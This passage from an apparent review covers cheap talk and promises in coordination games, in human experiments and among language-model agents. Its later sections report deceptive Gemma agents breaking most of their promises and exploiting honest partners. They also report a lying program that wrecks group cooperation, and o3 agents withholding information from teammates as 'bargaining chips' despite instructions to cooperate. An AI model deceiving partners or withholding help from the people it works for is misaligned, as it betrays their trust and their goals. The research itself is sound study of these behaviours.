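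Farrell and Rabin accept the force of this argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt stag. Farrell had suggested in 1988 that whether talk is credible depends on when the speaker decides what to hunt. If the speaker has already decided, Aumann's argument is compelling, because a hare hunter loses nothing by lying. If the speaker decides after talking, one who promises to hunt stag and expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise, which brings 9 instead of 8. The listener can work this out and so has a reason to believe the promise.

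Charness (2000) points out in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that both positions are consistent. If players expect others to believe their promises, they keep them, which makes the belief correct. The disbelief is also correct if players expect it, because they then make the same promises but hunt hare.

The same problem affects promises in repeated dealings. In Skyrms's repeated game from the first section, a constant defector earns more against a conditional cooperator than against another defector, so it gains by persuading its partner to cooperate conditionally. Farrell and Rabin describe two competing firms, one of which says it will cut its output if the other does. Even if it were lying, it would profit from the other's restraint for at least one period. Farrell and Rabin still don't conclude that such talk is harmless, because antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices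 and the experimental evidence generally supports that policy.

### Reports of private information

Agents also report facts to each other that only they know, such as how many queries a job requires. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such reports can carry less information as the interests of sender and receiver diverge.

Farrell and Rabin explain the result with the example of a firm hiring Sally, who alone knows her ability. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she is good at it, she has no reason to lie. If she wants that job whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and the firm will learn nothing from her. Crawford and Sobel's model covers the cases in between, where Sally wants the firm to overestimate her ability by some amount b but no more, because she could not cope with a job that was far too hard.

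Sally cannot credibly report her exact ability, because if the firm believed her number, she would add b to it, and if the firm subtracted b, she would add more. But a vague report can be credible. Suppose abilities run from 0 to 1 and are all equally likely, b is 0.1, and Sally says only "low" or "high". There is an equilibrium in which she says "low" when her ability is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The firm then estimates her ability at 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If her true ability is 0.2, she would like the firm to think it is 0.3. Saying "high" would overshoot that by 0.35, while saying "low" falls short by only 0.15, so she tells the truth.

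In this example, the boundary between "low" and "high" is at 0.5 − 2b. The boundary reaches zero at b = 0.25, so Sally always says "high" and the firm learns nothing. When b is below about 0.08, she can credibly use at least three categories. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) notes that the sender can convey everything she knows only when her interests coincide with the receiver's, and that there is always also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message. It also reports some experimental support for the prediction that messages become less informative as preferences diverge.

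Two agents sharing a database might be able to report "light" or "heavy" demand truthfully even when neither could trust the other's exact figures. The precision of a credible report declines in many steps as the agents' interests diverge, whereas the credibility of a promise changes only at T = P and T = R.

### Promises between people in the Stag Hunt

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested a Stag Hunt in which mutual cooperation paid 1,000, defecting always paid 800, and cooperating alone paid nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs reached mutual cooperation without messages, 53 percent did when one player could announce an intention, and 90 percent did when both could. Crawford interprets the effect of the messages as reassurance. Cooperating in this game pays more on average only if a player believes the other will cooperate with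 a probability above 0.8, and when only one player speaks, that player gets no reassurance.

Defectors in this game get 800 whatever their partner does, so they gain nothing by lying about their plans. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared it with a version in which defectors get 900 if their partner cooperates and 700 if their partner defects, so they can gain by lying. Participants in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner. In the sessions with talk, both players typed what they intended to do before choosing.

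In the original game, talk raised the share of pairs reaching mutual cooperation from 2 to 70 percent. In the altered game, it rose only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both games. But when both players had promised, both kept their word in 137 of 148 cases in the original game and only 32 of 130 in the altered one. This strongly supports Aumann's argument.

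Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which the promise to cooperate was both self-committing and self-signalling. Mutual cooperation still paid 1,000, but mutual defection paid 900 and a lone defector got 700. When both players promised to cooperate, both did so in 18 of 25 cases. But only about half of all announcements were promises to cooperate, and most pairs settled on mutual defection. Few people thought the extra 100 was worth pursuing when mutual defection already paid 900. Credible messages help only if agents want to send them, which depends partly on how much more mutual cooperation pays than mutual defection.

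Charness obtained very different results in Barcelona with three Stag Hunts. In each game, a defector gained from the other player's cooperation, so Aumann's argument applied. When messages were allowed, one player in each pair wrote "I intend to play A" or "B" on a slip of paper before both chose. Both players cooperated 86 percent of the time with a message and 16 percent without one.

We can compare these experiments by checking whether the share of promises people kept exceeds the belief threshold, above which trusting a promise is worthwhile. For Clark and colleagues, the table shows the share of players who cooperated after both had promised, and for Charness, the share of senders who kept their promise.

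| Experiment | Who sent messages | Belief threshold | Promises kept | Mutual cooperation with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, original game | Both | 0.80 | 96% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, altered game | Both | 0.88 | 50% | 18.5% |
| Charness, three games | One | 0.67 to 0.88 | 94% | 86% |
| Charness, altered game of Clark and colleagues | One | 0.88 | 89% | 84% |

The last row comes from a follow-up in which Charness used the altered payoffs with one-way written messages. Talk worked well there, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why it failed in Manchester. The experiments also differed in who could send messages, whether people wrote or typed them, and who took part. Charness could not determine which of these differences mattered. Still, people in both places had good reason to respond as they did. Someone who needs to be 88 percent sure should not be persuaded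 by a promise that people keep only half the time.

Charness also tested Farrell's idea about timing by having senders choose their action before writing the message. Mutual cooperation fell to 38 percent. Of the six groups, two cooperated almost throughout, two almost entirely stopped cooperating, and two remained mixed. This suggests asking an agent for its message before it has settled on a plan.

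The three games in the main experiment had thresholds of 0.67, 0.86 and 0.88, yet mutual cooperation with talk was similar in all three, at 84, 88 and 86 percent. Charness varied only the lone cooperator's payoff across these games. Cooperating with a cooperator always earned 10 points more than defecting against one, half of what mutual cooperation added over mutual defection. In that respect, all three games resemble ours at T = 2, so they provide no evidence about whether talk works as well at T = 2.9, near the boundary with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

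### When people want different agreements

In Battle of the Sexes, "I am going to the opera" is both self-committing and self-signalling, but two such messages can contradict each other. In an experiment by Cooper and colleagues that Crawford reviews, pairs chose the same place 95 percent of the time when one person could announce a plan, 55 percent when both could, and 63 percent when both could over several rounds. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, they found that messages from both players worked best. Agents that need reassurance should therefore both speak, while agents that disagree about which agreement to make may do better if only one speaks. The speaker usually gets its preferred outcome, so the agents may also disagree about who should speak.

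Unequal gains can also make talk less effective in a Stag Hunt. Agranov reports in *Communication in Games* that talk was highly effective when both players gained from reaching the better equilibrium but had little effect when only one did. The survey also describes public goods experiments in which face-to-face talk raised contributions when members differed in their starting money or in how much they benefited from the common pot, but not when they differed in both. In another experiment, talk overcame unequal starting resources in seven of eight groups sharing a common resource. The evidence is too limited to say how much inequality talk can overcome.

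### Talk across three games

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) is the most direct test in humans of whether talk works better when conflict is lower. Students in Pittsburgh played ten rounds each of a Stag Hunt, Chicken and a Prisoner's Dilemma, changing partners every round. In some sessions, one randomly chosen player in each pair sent a message naming an action before both players chose. Other participants played without messages.

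| Game | Cooperation without talk | Cooperation with talk | Promises to cooperate that senders kept | Receivers who cooperated after a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 61% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Chicken | 54% | 56% | 62% | 62% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 22% | 40% | 51% | 50% |

As expected, people kept promises and believed them most often in the Stag Hunt, where a defector got the same payoff whatever the other player did. But talk increased cooperation by almost as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma (18 percentage points) as in the Stag Hunt (23 points). The Stag Hunt increase was not statistically significant, although the increases in payoffs and in how often players made matching choices in that game were. Conflict of interest was a better predictor of how far people could rely on promises than of how much talk would change their behaviour.

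Charness also used a Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly to check whether people kept written promises simply because they had written them. They didn't, as senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time but players cooperated in only 10 percent of their choices. The dilemma was much stronger than in Pittsburgh. The gain from exploiting a cooperator was 1.5 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, compared with one third in Pittsburgh. This may explain the lower cooperation, but Charness did not run the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, so we can't tell whether talk had any effect there.

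Reviews covering many more experiments find that talk helps in social dilemmas. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually failed to explain people's choices, and that being able to talk was among the conditions that raised cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect estimates and found that talk raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average, a large effect by the usual conventions in psychology. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Talk also helped more in larger groups, even though agreements might seem harder to reach there.

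These averages combine very different kinds of talk. According to Agranov, messages that only name an intended action have little or no effect in most social dilemmas, and unrestricted written conversation works better. Seeing the other person helps further, since in public goods games video conferences work as well as meeting in person, while audio alone works less well. So if one-line promises fail in a Prisoner's Dilemma, that is weak evidence that a full conversation would fail too.

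### Why people keep promises that cost them

One explanation is that people feel guilty about breaking a promise. Suppose two agents promise to cooperate in our game at T = 4, and breaking the promise to a partner who kept it causes guilt equivalent to losing 1.5 points. A lone defector's payoff then falls from 4 to 2.5, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt with a belief threshold of 0.67. If an agent feels equally guilty when its partner has also broken the promise, its payoff from mutual defection falls from 1 to −0.5. That is less than the 0 it would get by cooperating alone, so cooperating becomes dominant. In both cases, the promise changes how much the players value the outcomes, but not the points they earn. Farrell and Rabin similarly observe that people often treat a Prisoner's Dilemma with moderate stakes as a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate if the other does.

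Talk can also help people judge whom they are dealing with. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to separate this effect from those of promises and of feeling closer to the other person. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed about 74 percent of that increase, or some 41 points, to people recognising how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. In the published version, commitment through promises was also important but was not the largest factor. If this is right, much of the value of conversation comes from information that a one-word promise can't convey.

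Others emphasise the group, suggesting that discussion may lead people to identify with one another and care about their joint result, or may remind them of social norms such as keeping one's word. In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) considers both accounts and argues for norms. Group identity would require an AI agent to value its partners' payoffs, while a norm could lead even an agent that doesn't care about its partners to keep a promise.

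The form of a promise matters too. Agranov describes experiments with a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another who may then take advantage. Messages the second player wrote freely made the first somewhat more willing to take the risk, but the ready-made sentence "I promise to choose Roll" (the cooperative action) did not. In a different trust game, Bracht and Feltovich found that cheap talk had little effect, while letting players see their partner's past actions raised cooperation substantially.

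In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner examined whether agreements need sanctions behind them. Groups drew on a shared resource that each member was tempted to overuse. Face-to-face discussion greatly improved their results, even though nothing enforced the agreements they reached. Letting members fine each other without discussion helped much less, because the fines and the cost of imposing them used up much of the gain. The groups that did best talked and then chose their own system of fines. *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2013) cites the work among experiments in which people paid to punish free-riders and cooperation rose. The 1992 results suggest that talk can partly replace sanctions, and can also make them more effective by giving people an agreement to enforce.

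### What to expect from agents

For agents that want only to maximise their own points, we can predict from T whether talk will be enough. When T is below 1, talk should work, because an agent has no reason to lie about its plans or break its promise. When T is between 1 and 3, talk can work, but only if agents expect others to keep their promises. The belief threshold rises with T. At T = 2, cooperating after hearing a promise earns more than defecting if agents break fewer than half of their promises, but at T = 2.9 only if they break fewer than one in eleven. Even a small amount of lying or error could therefore make talk fail when T is just below 3. Above T = 3, promises should have no effect.

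Agents that are reluctant to break promises, as people are, may keep them even above the boundary. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate will keep its promise if its reluctance to break it is worth more than T − R, which is 0.1 points at T = 3.1 and 2 points at T = 5. Language models might have acquired such a reluctance from human writing or from training that rewards honesty. If they have, the benefit of talk should decline gradually as T rises above 3. Otherwise, it should already be gone at T = 3.1.

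## Testing talk among language-model agents

Experiments can show whether language models keep promises only when doing so earns them points, or are also reluctant to break their word, as long as the games differ in little besides the points earned for keeping a promise.

### What a sound test needs

The basic experiment compares groups of the same models playing the same game with and without messages. Ideally, the experimenter changes only T, in small steps on either side of R, and the agents make one decision per game. Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt between plans, as in Skyrms's example, and talk may then work because the game has changed. Repeated games are still worth running as a separate test, because many agents will deal with each other more than once.

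Models can also appear to cooperate for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. A model may tend to choose whichever action the prompt lists first, so the experimenter should give the actions neutral labels and swap the labels in half the games. Copies of one model may make the same choice without any talk, so the experimenter should test groups of different models as well as groups of copies. A message also lengthens the prompt, which may change a model's choice regardless of the message's content. To check for this, the experimenter should give some agents an irrelevant sentence in place of their partner's message.

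The experimenter should record each promise, the action that followed it and the points the agents earned. As we did for people, we can then compare the belief threshold with the share of promises that agents keep. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

### One word in a four-player Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, devised the four-player Stag Hunt described in the first section, in which each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt stag. They used Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. In groups of two pairs of models from the same family, the cooperation rate rose from 52.2 percent without messages to 100 percent when each agent could broadcast one word before acting. In groups of four different models, the rate rose from 0 to 96.7 percent.

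The last figure comes from *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, which Lahlou co-wrote. The 2025 version of the study gives 48.3 percent instead, which looks like a counting error that halved the result. The same table gives 50 percent for the same-family groups with messages, but those agents averaged 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if everyone always hunted stag.

The agents quickly settled on "stag" as a signal. The word made up 73 percent of the messages in cooperative rounds, and words that don't name an action, such as "together", worked less well. Talk should work best in this kind of Stag Hunt, because a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do (T = P) and so gains nothing by lying about its plans.

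Madmoun and Lahlou tested messages in a public goods game, the closest they came to testing them in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of four agents could contribute up to 20 tokens a round and then pay to fine the others. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so an agent lost 0.6 tokens for each token it contributed. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent, but the average payoff fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou think other agents exploited and fined those that signalled cooperation.

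Another possibility is that the games with messages may have lasted only six rounds, although Madmoun and Lahlou describe the games as lasting ten. In a second version, with a factor of 4, agents with messages contributed everything and ended with 480 tokens each, exactly what full contribution earns in six rounds at 80 tokens a round. The games without messages must have been longer, since six rounds with 55 percent contributions could not have produced their average of 458 tokens. If all the games with messages lasted six rounds, talk raised the payoff in the first version too, from about 18 to 21 tokens a round.

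In the version with a factor of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent. In a group of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview), contributions rose from 0 to 100 percent. With this factor, each contributed token returns exactly one token to its contributor, so an agent loses nothing by contributing. The results therefore support the claim that talk is enough when there is little conflict of interest, but they are not evidence that talk solves a social dilemma.

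### Four games and 19,200 pairs

Lorè and colleagues made the largest comparison between games. They tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each playing against a copy of itself. They presented every game in six settings, such as business, teamwork and international relations.

| Game | Both cooperate, no messages | Both cooperate, messages | Points per agent per round, no messages | Points per agent per round, messages |
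|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 58% | 83% | 3.40 | 4.43 |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Chicken | 48% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 72% | 2.34 | 2.74 |

Talk increased joint cooperation by 30 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 27 in the Stag Hunt, so the benefit did not shrink as the conflict grew. Joint cooperation also rose by 26 points in Harmony, where agents shouldn't need to talk to cooperate.

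The Harmony result may help explain what happened. Without messages, 92 percent of the Qwen agents and 83 percent of the Granite agents changed their action after every round. In Harmony, both agents did so in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. An agent choosing at random would change its action at most half the time on average, so the switching was systematic, and it made no sense given the payoffs. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may have avoided repeating their last action, but did not test this. With messages, the switching largely stopped.

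The table below gives each model's own rate of cooperation in the two games that matter most here.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, no messages | Prisoner's Dilemma, messages | Stag Hunt, no messages | Stag Hunt, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% | 91% | 48% | 92% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% | 76% | 57% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 82% | 91% | 92% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% | 80% | 87% | 86% |

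Most of the average gain came from Qwen and Granite, the two models that had alternated. For Gemma and Falcon, talk added about 10 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and almost nothing in the Stag Hunt, where they already cooperated about nine times in ten. They therefore had little room to improve in the game where talk should help most.

The cooperative action was A in every game, so a tendency to pick A after reading a message would look the same as cooperation. Lorè and colleagues ran a control with unrelated text. They changed only the latest message in games that had already been played, then calculated how likely each model was to switch actions from one round to the next. Qwen's probability of switching fell by 13 percentage points with a real message from its partner and by 7 with unrelated text such as "The sky is blue". For Falcon, real and unrelated text had about the same effect,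 and for Gemma and Granite a real message made almost no immediate difference. When the unrelated text was presented as a message from the partner, all four models became more likely to switch. Some of the steadying effect therefore came from the extra text, but the control did not measure how much that text contributed to the rise in cooperation.

### Steadier play and better play

Lorè and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to study how often agents switch actions. The switching rate, averaged over all models, games and settings, fell from 63.8 percent without messages to 18.9 percent with them. Of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, agents switched significantly less often in 71 and more often in five, all five in social or team settings.

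Agents can have a low switching rate and still do badly. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that always defect never switch, and each earns 1 point per round. Two that alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection switch every round but average 2 points. Two that always cooperate also never switch, and each earns 3. An agent may also have good reason to switch, for example when its partner stops cooperating. Here, steadier play mostly meant steadier cooperation, as the higher payoffs show.

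### When messages failed to help

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the ideal design, because it included games with a single decision and several kinds of meaningless message. Pairs of GPT-4o agents played four games, either once or for ten rounds. Each agent was instructed to be cooperative or selfish, and neither knew which the other was. Some pairs exchanged messages in English, others sent each other ten numbers, and others received random numbers inserted by the program.

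In the one-shot games, messages in English reduced cooperation between a cooperative agent and a selfish one, in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But they raised cooperation between two selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while numeric messages did not, so the content of the messages seems to have mattered there. In the ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues compared choices in the last round. Cooperation was higher with English messages than in the other conditions for mixed pairs in both games, and for selfish pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents knew how many rounds they would play, so they were not cooperating in the last round to protect future dealings.

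However, the agents may not have faced a Stag Hunt. The numbers in the payoff table form a Stag Hunt only if players try to maximize them, but Buscemi and colleagues call them penalties, and players who try to minimize them are playing Chicken. The numbers listed for Chicken form a Prisoner's Dilemma in both cases. Those listed for the Prisoner's Dilemma are correct either way, so that part of the experiment is easier to interpret.

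In an earlier paper, *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, the same researchers (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) concluded that talk fosters cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and reduces coordination in Battle of the Sexes. Their results are less clear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick did better with messages in Arabic and in most of the English games, but worse in Vietnamese. GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in all three languages.

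In Battle of the Sexes, Llama did at least as well with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse with them in English and Arabic. GPT-4o pairs became better at choosing the same option over ten rounds, but they improved more without messages. Each configuration had only ten games, and the margins of error were wide. Buscemi and colleagues had both agents send a message every time. People coordinated much better in this game when only one of them could announce a plan, so these results don't show that talk in general is useless to agents that prefer different agreements.

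### Honest and deceptive agents

The effect of a message also depends on the sender's aims. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) instructed copies of Gemma 3 12B to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Pairs played 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as ours at T = 5. The program reversed one action in ten at random, so an agent could not be sure whether its partner had defected on purpose.

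Each round's prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round. If we ignore the accidents, two agents that cooperate until the other defects can expect 10 points each. If one of them always defects instead, it can expect 7.3 and its partner 2.3. If both always defect, they can expect 3.3 each. These two plans form a Stag Hunt with a belief threshold of only 0.27, so talk should be able to help.

Messages helped honest agents return to cooperation. Neutral agents lied in about 1 percent of cases, and they could use messages to explain an accident or propose a fresh start. After both agents had defected, neutral agents returned to cooperation 22 percent of the time with messages and 9 percent without. Deceptive agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate, and their games tended to end in mutual defection. Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average payoffs into a model of a population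 in which more successful types spread. Deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages, but a population of deceptive agents was stable in 26 percent of the simulations without messages.

Talk had very different effects in a public goods game, where four agents shared a supply of apples. In each round an agent could harvest apples for itself or clean up pollution that would otherwise reduce everyone's harvest. The table shows what happened when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

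| Points per round | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which they harvested, and the other agents cleaned more when they could exchange messages. Pollution fell and there were more apples, but the deceptive agent took most of them. Talk raised total welfare but hurt the three agents that did most of the cleaning. In groups without a deceptive agent, talk slightly reduced total welfare because the agents cleaned too much and harvested too little.

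Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that talk amplifies an agent's existing disposition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can protect itself from a liar by refusing to cooperate further. In the public goods game, it can't clean for its honest partners without also cleaning for the liar. This difference is a plausible explanation, but the Prisoner's Dilemma also had two players and private messages, while the public goods game had four players and public messages. Letting agents in the public goods game exclude a liar from the harvest would make it clearer whether that ability makes the difference.

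### False messages in a Stag Hunt

Even in the four-player Stag Hunt, where talk works well, one unreliable agent can undo its benefits. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* replaced one of the four models with a program that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. Groups of four models had succeeded in 77 percent of rounds, but groups that included the program could never succeed, because the game requires all four players to hunt stag.

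In the first round, the honest agents chose to hunt stag 98 percent of the time. In the second, they still did so 43 percent of the time, although hunting stag could now earn them nothing. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually gave up on stag for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying. Models that kept trying averaged 0.45 points a round, compared with 2.42 for those that gave up. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave up for good in groups of four, but did so less consistently in larger groups.

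In another version, the liar hunted hare only half the time. If the three honest agents had kept hunting stag, each would have averaged 5 points a round, more than the 3 points from hunting hare. Instead, their cooperation rate fell from 97 to 48 percent over five rounds. All four agents hunted stag together only 12 percent of the time, and the honest agents averaged 2.37 points. Agents can therefore stop trusting promises that are still worth relying on.

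A self-interested agent has no reason to tell this lie, so the danger here comes from faulty or sabotaged agents. Where T is greater than P, ordinary agents could be a danger too.

Groups also succeeded in only 5 percent of rounds when each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages and was told so in the prompt. When the program hid the same messages without telling the agents, groups succeeded in every round. The researchers infer that agents reacted to knowing that information was missing, rather than to its absence. However, the prompts that described who could see which messages also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the other prompts left out the number of players. The wording accounts for part of the difference, because even when every agent could see every message, groups succeeded in only 70 percent of rounds with the first wording and in all of them with the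 second.

Groups can tolerate more false reports if they need fewer cooperators. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, in groups of identical agents that acted in turn. In the main setting, the hunt succeeded if at least three of five agents hunted stag. The program reversed some agents' choices, both in the reports that later agents saw and in the actions that counted toward the hunt. Groups succeeded in 97 percent of rounds with one such agent and in 12 percent with four.

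Most of that fall came from the program reversing agents' choices rather than from lost trust. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of the choices, only one stag hunter remains. Liu and colleagues calculated that the agents' original choices would have produced success in 78 percent of rounds even with four corrupted agents. The false reports seem to have had some influence, since agents that had seen a larger share of "stag" reports were more likely to choose stag. But the study included no five-agent games without corruption for comparison. The prompt also told agents to help the group reach the best outcome, so they may have been more willing to take a risk than agents that care only about their own points.

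### How closely the results follow the boundary

The evidence that talk is enough in the Stag Hunt comes mostly from games in which a defector gains nothing from its partner's cooperation, so Aumann's objection does not apply to them. It does apply to Lorè and colleagues' Stag Hunt, where a defector gets 3 points if its partner cooperates and 1 if it doesn't. But the two models that didn't habitually alternate already cooperated so often in that game that talk could hardly help. So we know little about whether language models can use promises to overcome distrust when they also have a reason to lie.

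Talk often raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the largest increases came from repeated games. Over the ten rounds that Lorè and colleagues used, two agents that cooperate until the other defects earn 30 points each, while a constant defector facing one of them earns 14. An agent that expects a long game therefore has a selfish reason to keep its promise if it thinks its partner will too. Selfish GPT-4o agents also cooperated more with messages in one-shot games and in a last round that they knew was the last, which is stronger evidence against the claim that agents need an institution to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But GPT-4o did slightly worse with messages in the Prisoner's Dilemmas that Buscemi and colleagues ran in 2025, so even this result may depend on the payoffs or the prompt.

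Another reason for caution is that every comparison of play with and without messages used models released by spring 2025, many of them small. Newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, appeared only in experiments where all agents could communicate, so we can't tell how much they gained from it. More capable models might be better at seeing that defecting scores higher and break their promises more often, or their training might make them more reluctant to lie. These two possibilities would lead to different results when T is close to R, but none of the experiments varied T in small steps around R. A one-shot game with T slightly above R would be a good first test of whether a particular group of agents can rely on talk, provided it is played by the models intended for use.

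## Recognising failures that conflict of interest does not cause

Suppose both trading agents are still using the old ordering system on Monday. They have failed to cooperate, although neither gains by breaking the agreement. One of them may have misread its payoffs, missed the message giving the day of the switch, or doubted that the other would switch. A fine for using the old system might solve the problem, but a clearer prompt or a second message might also work and would take fewer resources.

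We should therefore ask the questions below in order before blaming a failure on a conflict of interest, because an agent that has misread its payoffs may look distrustful, and one that distrusts its partner may look selfish.

| Question | A way to test it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Do the agents understand the payoffs? | Change the payoffs to those of a Harmony game | Clearer wording or a more capable model |
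| Does the information they need reach them? | Give every agent all of it directly | Rules for sharing and checking information |
| Do they trust each other? | Pair each agent with a program it knows will cooperate | Talk or binding commitments |
| Do they gain by defecting? | See whether they still defect against that program | Institutions that change the payoffs |

### Understanding the payoffs

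An agent that wants points and understands the payoffs will always cooperate in a Harmony game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested this on two kinds of language model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperated in every round, but non-reasoning models often did not. The non-reasoning models reacted to the partner's reputation, strategy and displays of emotion, none of which should matter in this game. They mostly cooperated with generous partners, but probably because they were copying them.

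An agent may even misunderstand the goal of the game. Huynh and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, playing a Prisoner's Dilemma in Vietnamese with small penalties, seemed to be trying to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them.

Asking the agents about the rules is not a sufficient check. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), groups of models had to contribute money to prevent a loss that would otherwise occur with a known probability. The models answered every question about the rules correctly. When the probability rose from 10 to 90 percent, three of them also mostly switched their answer about which choice was worth more, as they should have. Yet their contributions barely changed.

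An agent can also understand its payoffs but care more about something else. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports that all its models could tell which of two actions gave them the higher payoff, 0.50 rather than 0.45. Some still chose the lower payoff, and one model consistently put safety first in its explanations.

Questioning agents during play can give a fuller picture. In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ask each agent after every action what state the task is in, what it thinks its partners intend and why it acted as it did. They then score how far the agents share an understanding. But a high score does not guarantee good teamwork. In the standard version of a trading task, Llama 4 agents scored 0.88 but accepted none of the trades they were offered, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents scored 0.79 and accepted 37 percent.

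### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an office game in which agents have no reason to withhold help. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, and each starts with different pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four pieces and earns it $10,000. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can send unlimited messages and keep a copy of any piece they send. The prompt tells them all to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate.

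Sending a piece neither raises nor lowers the sender's own revenue, so greed and fear are both zero. Sending is better for an agent that follows its instructions. A program that asked for everything it needed, answered every request and submitted each finished task immediately completed 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34 (17 percent of that), and the weaker o3-mini completed 103 (50 percent). General ability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, though eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

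A poor result could mean that agents were unwilling to send information or that they were bad at asking for it and using it. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program requested every missing piece of information on the agents' behalf, and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the agents made their own requests and a program answered them all truthfully. The table shows output as a share of the 204 tasks.

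| Model | Normal play | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well once it no longer had to make requests, so its main problem was competence. The top three models did well only when they no longer had to answer requests, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information. The private notes that agents wrote each round support this for o3. About 39 percent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes.

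The evidence of withholding is much weaker for o3-mini. In normal play it answered 95 percent of requests, and only 0.1 percent of its notes mentioned withholding. Its output nevertheless fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests, partly because its agents then submitted only 61 percent of the tasks for which they already had every piece, compared with 95 percent in normal play. Withholding cannot explain that drop in submissions, but the many automatic requests might have distracted the agents from their own tasks. The same may be partly true of o3, which submitted fewer than half of its completable tasks whenever it had to answer requests, and all of them when it did not.

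The o3 agents bargained over information, although they could give it away and still have it, so even their bargaining does not show a conflict of interest. They may have misjudged the game, or they may have expected others to share only in exchange, which would be a failure of trust.

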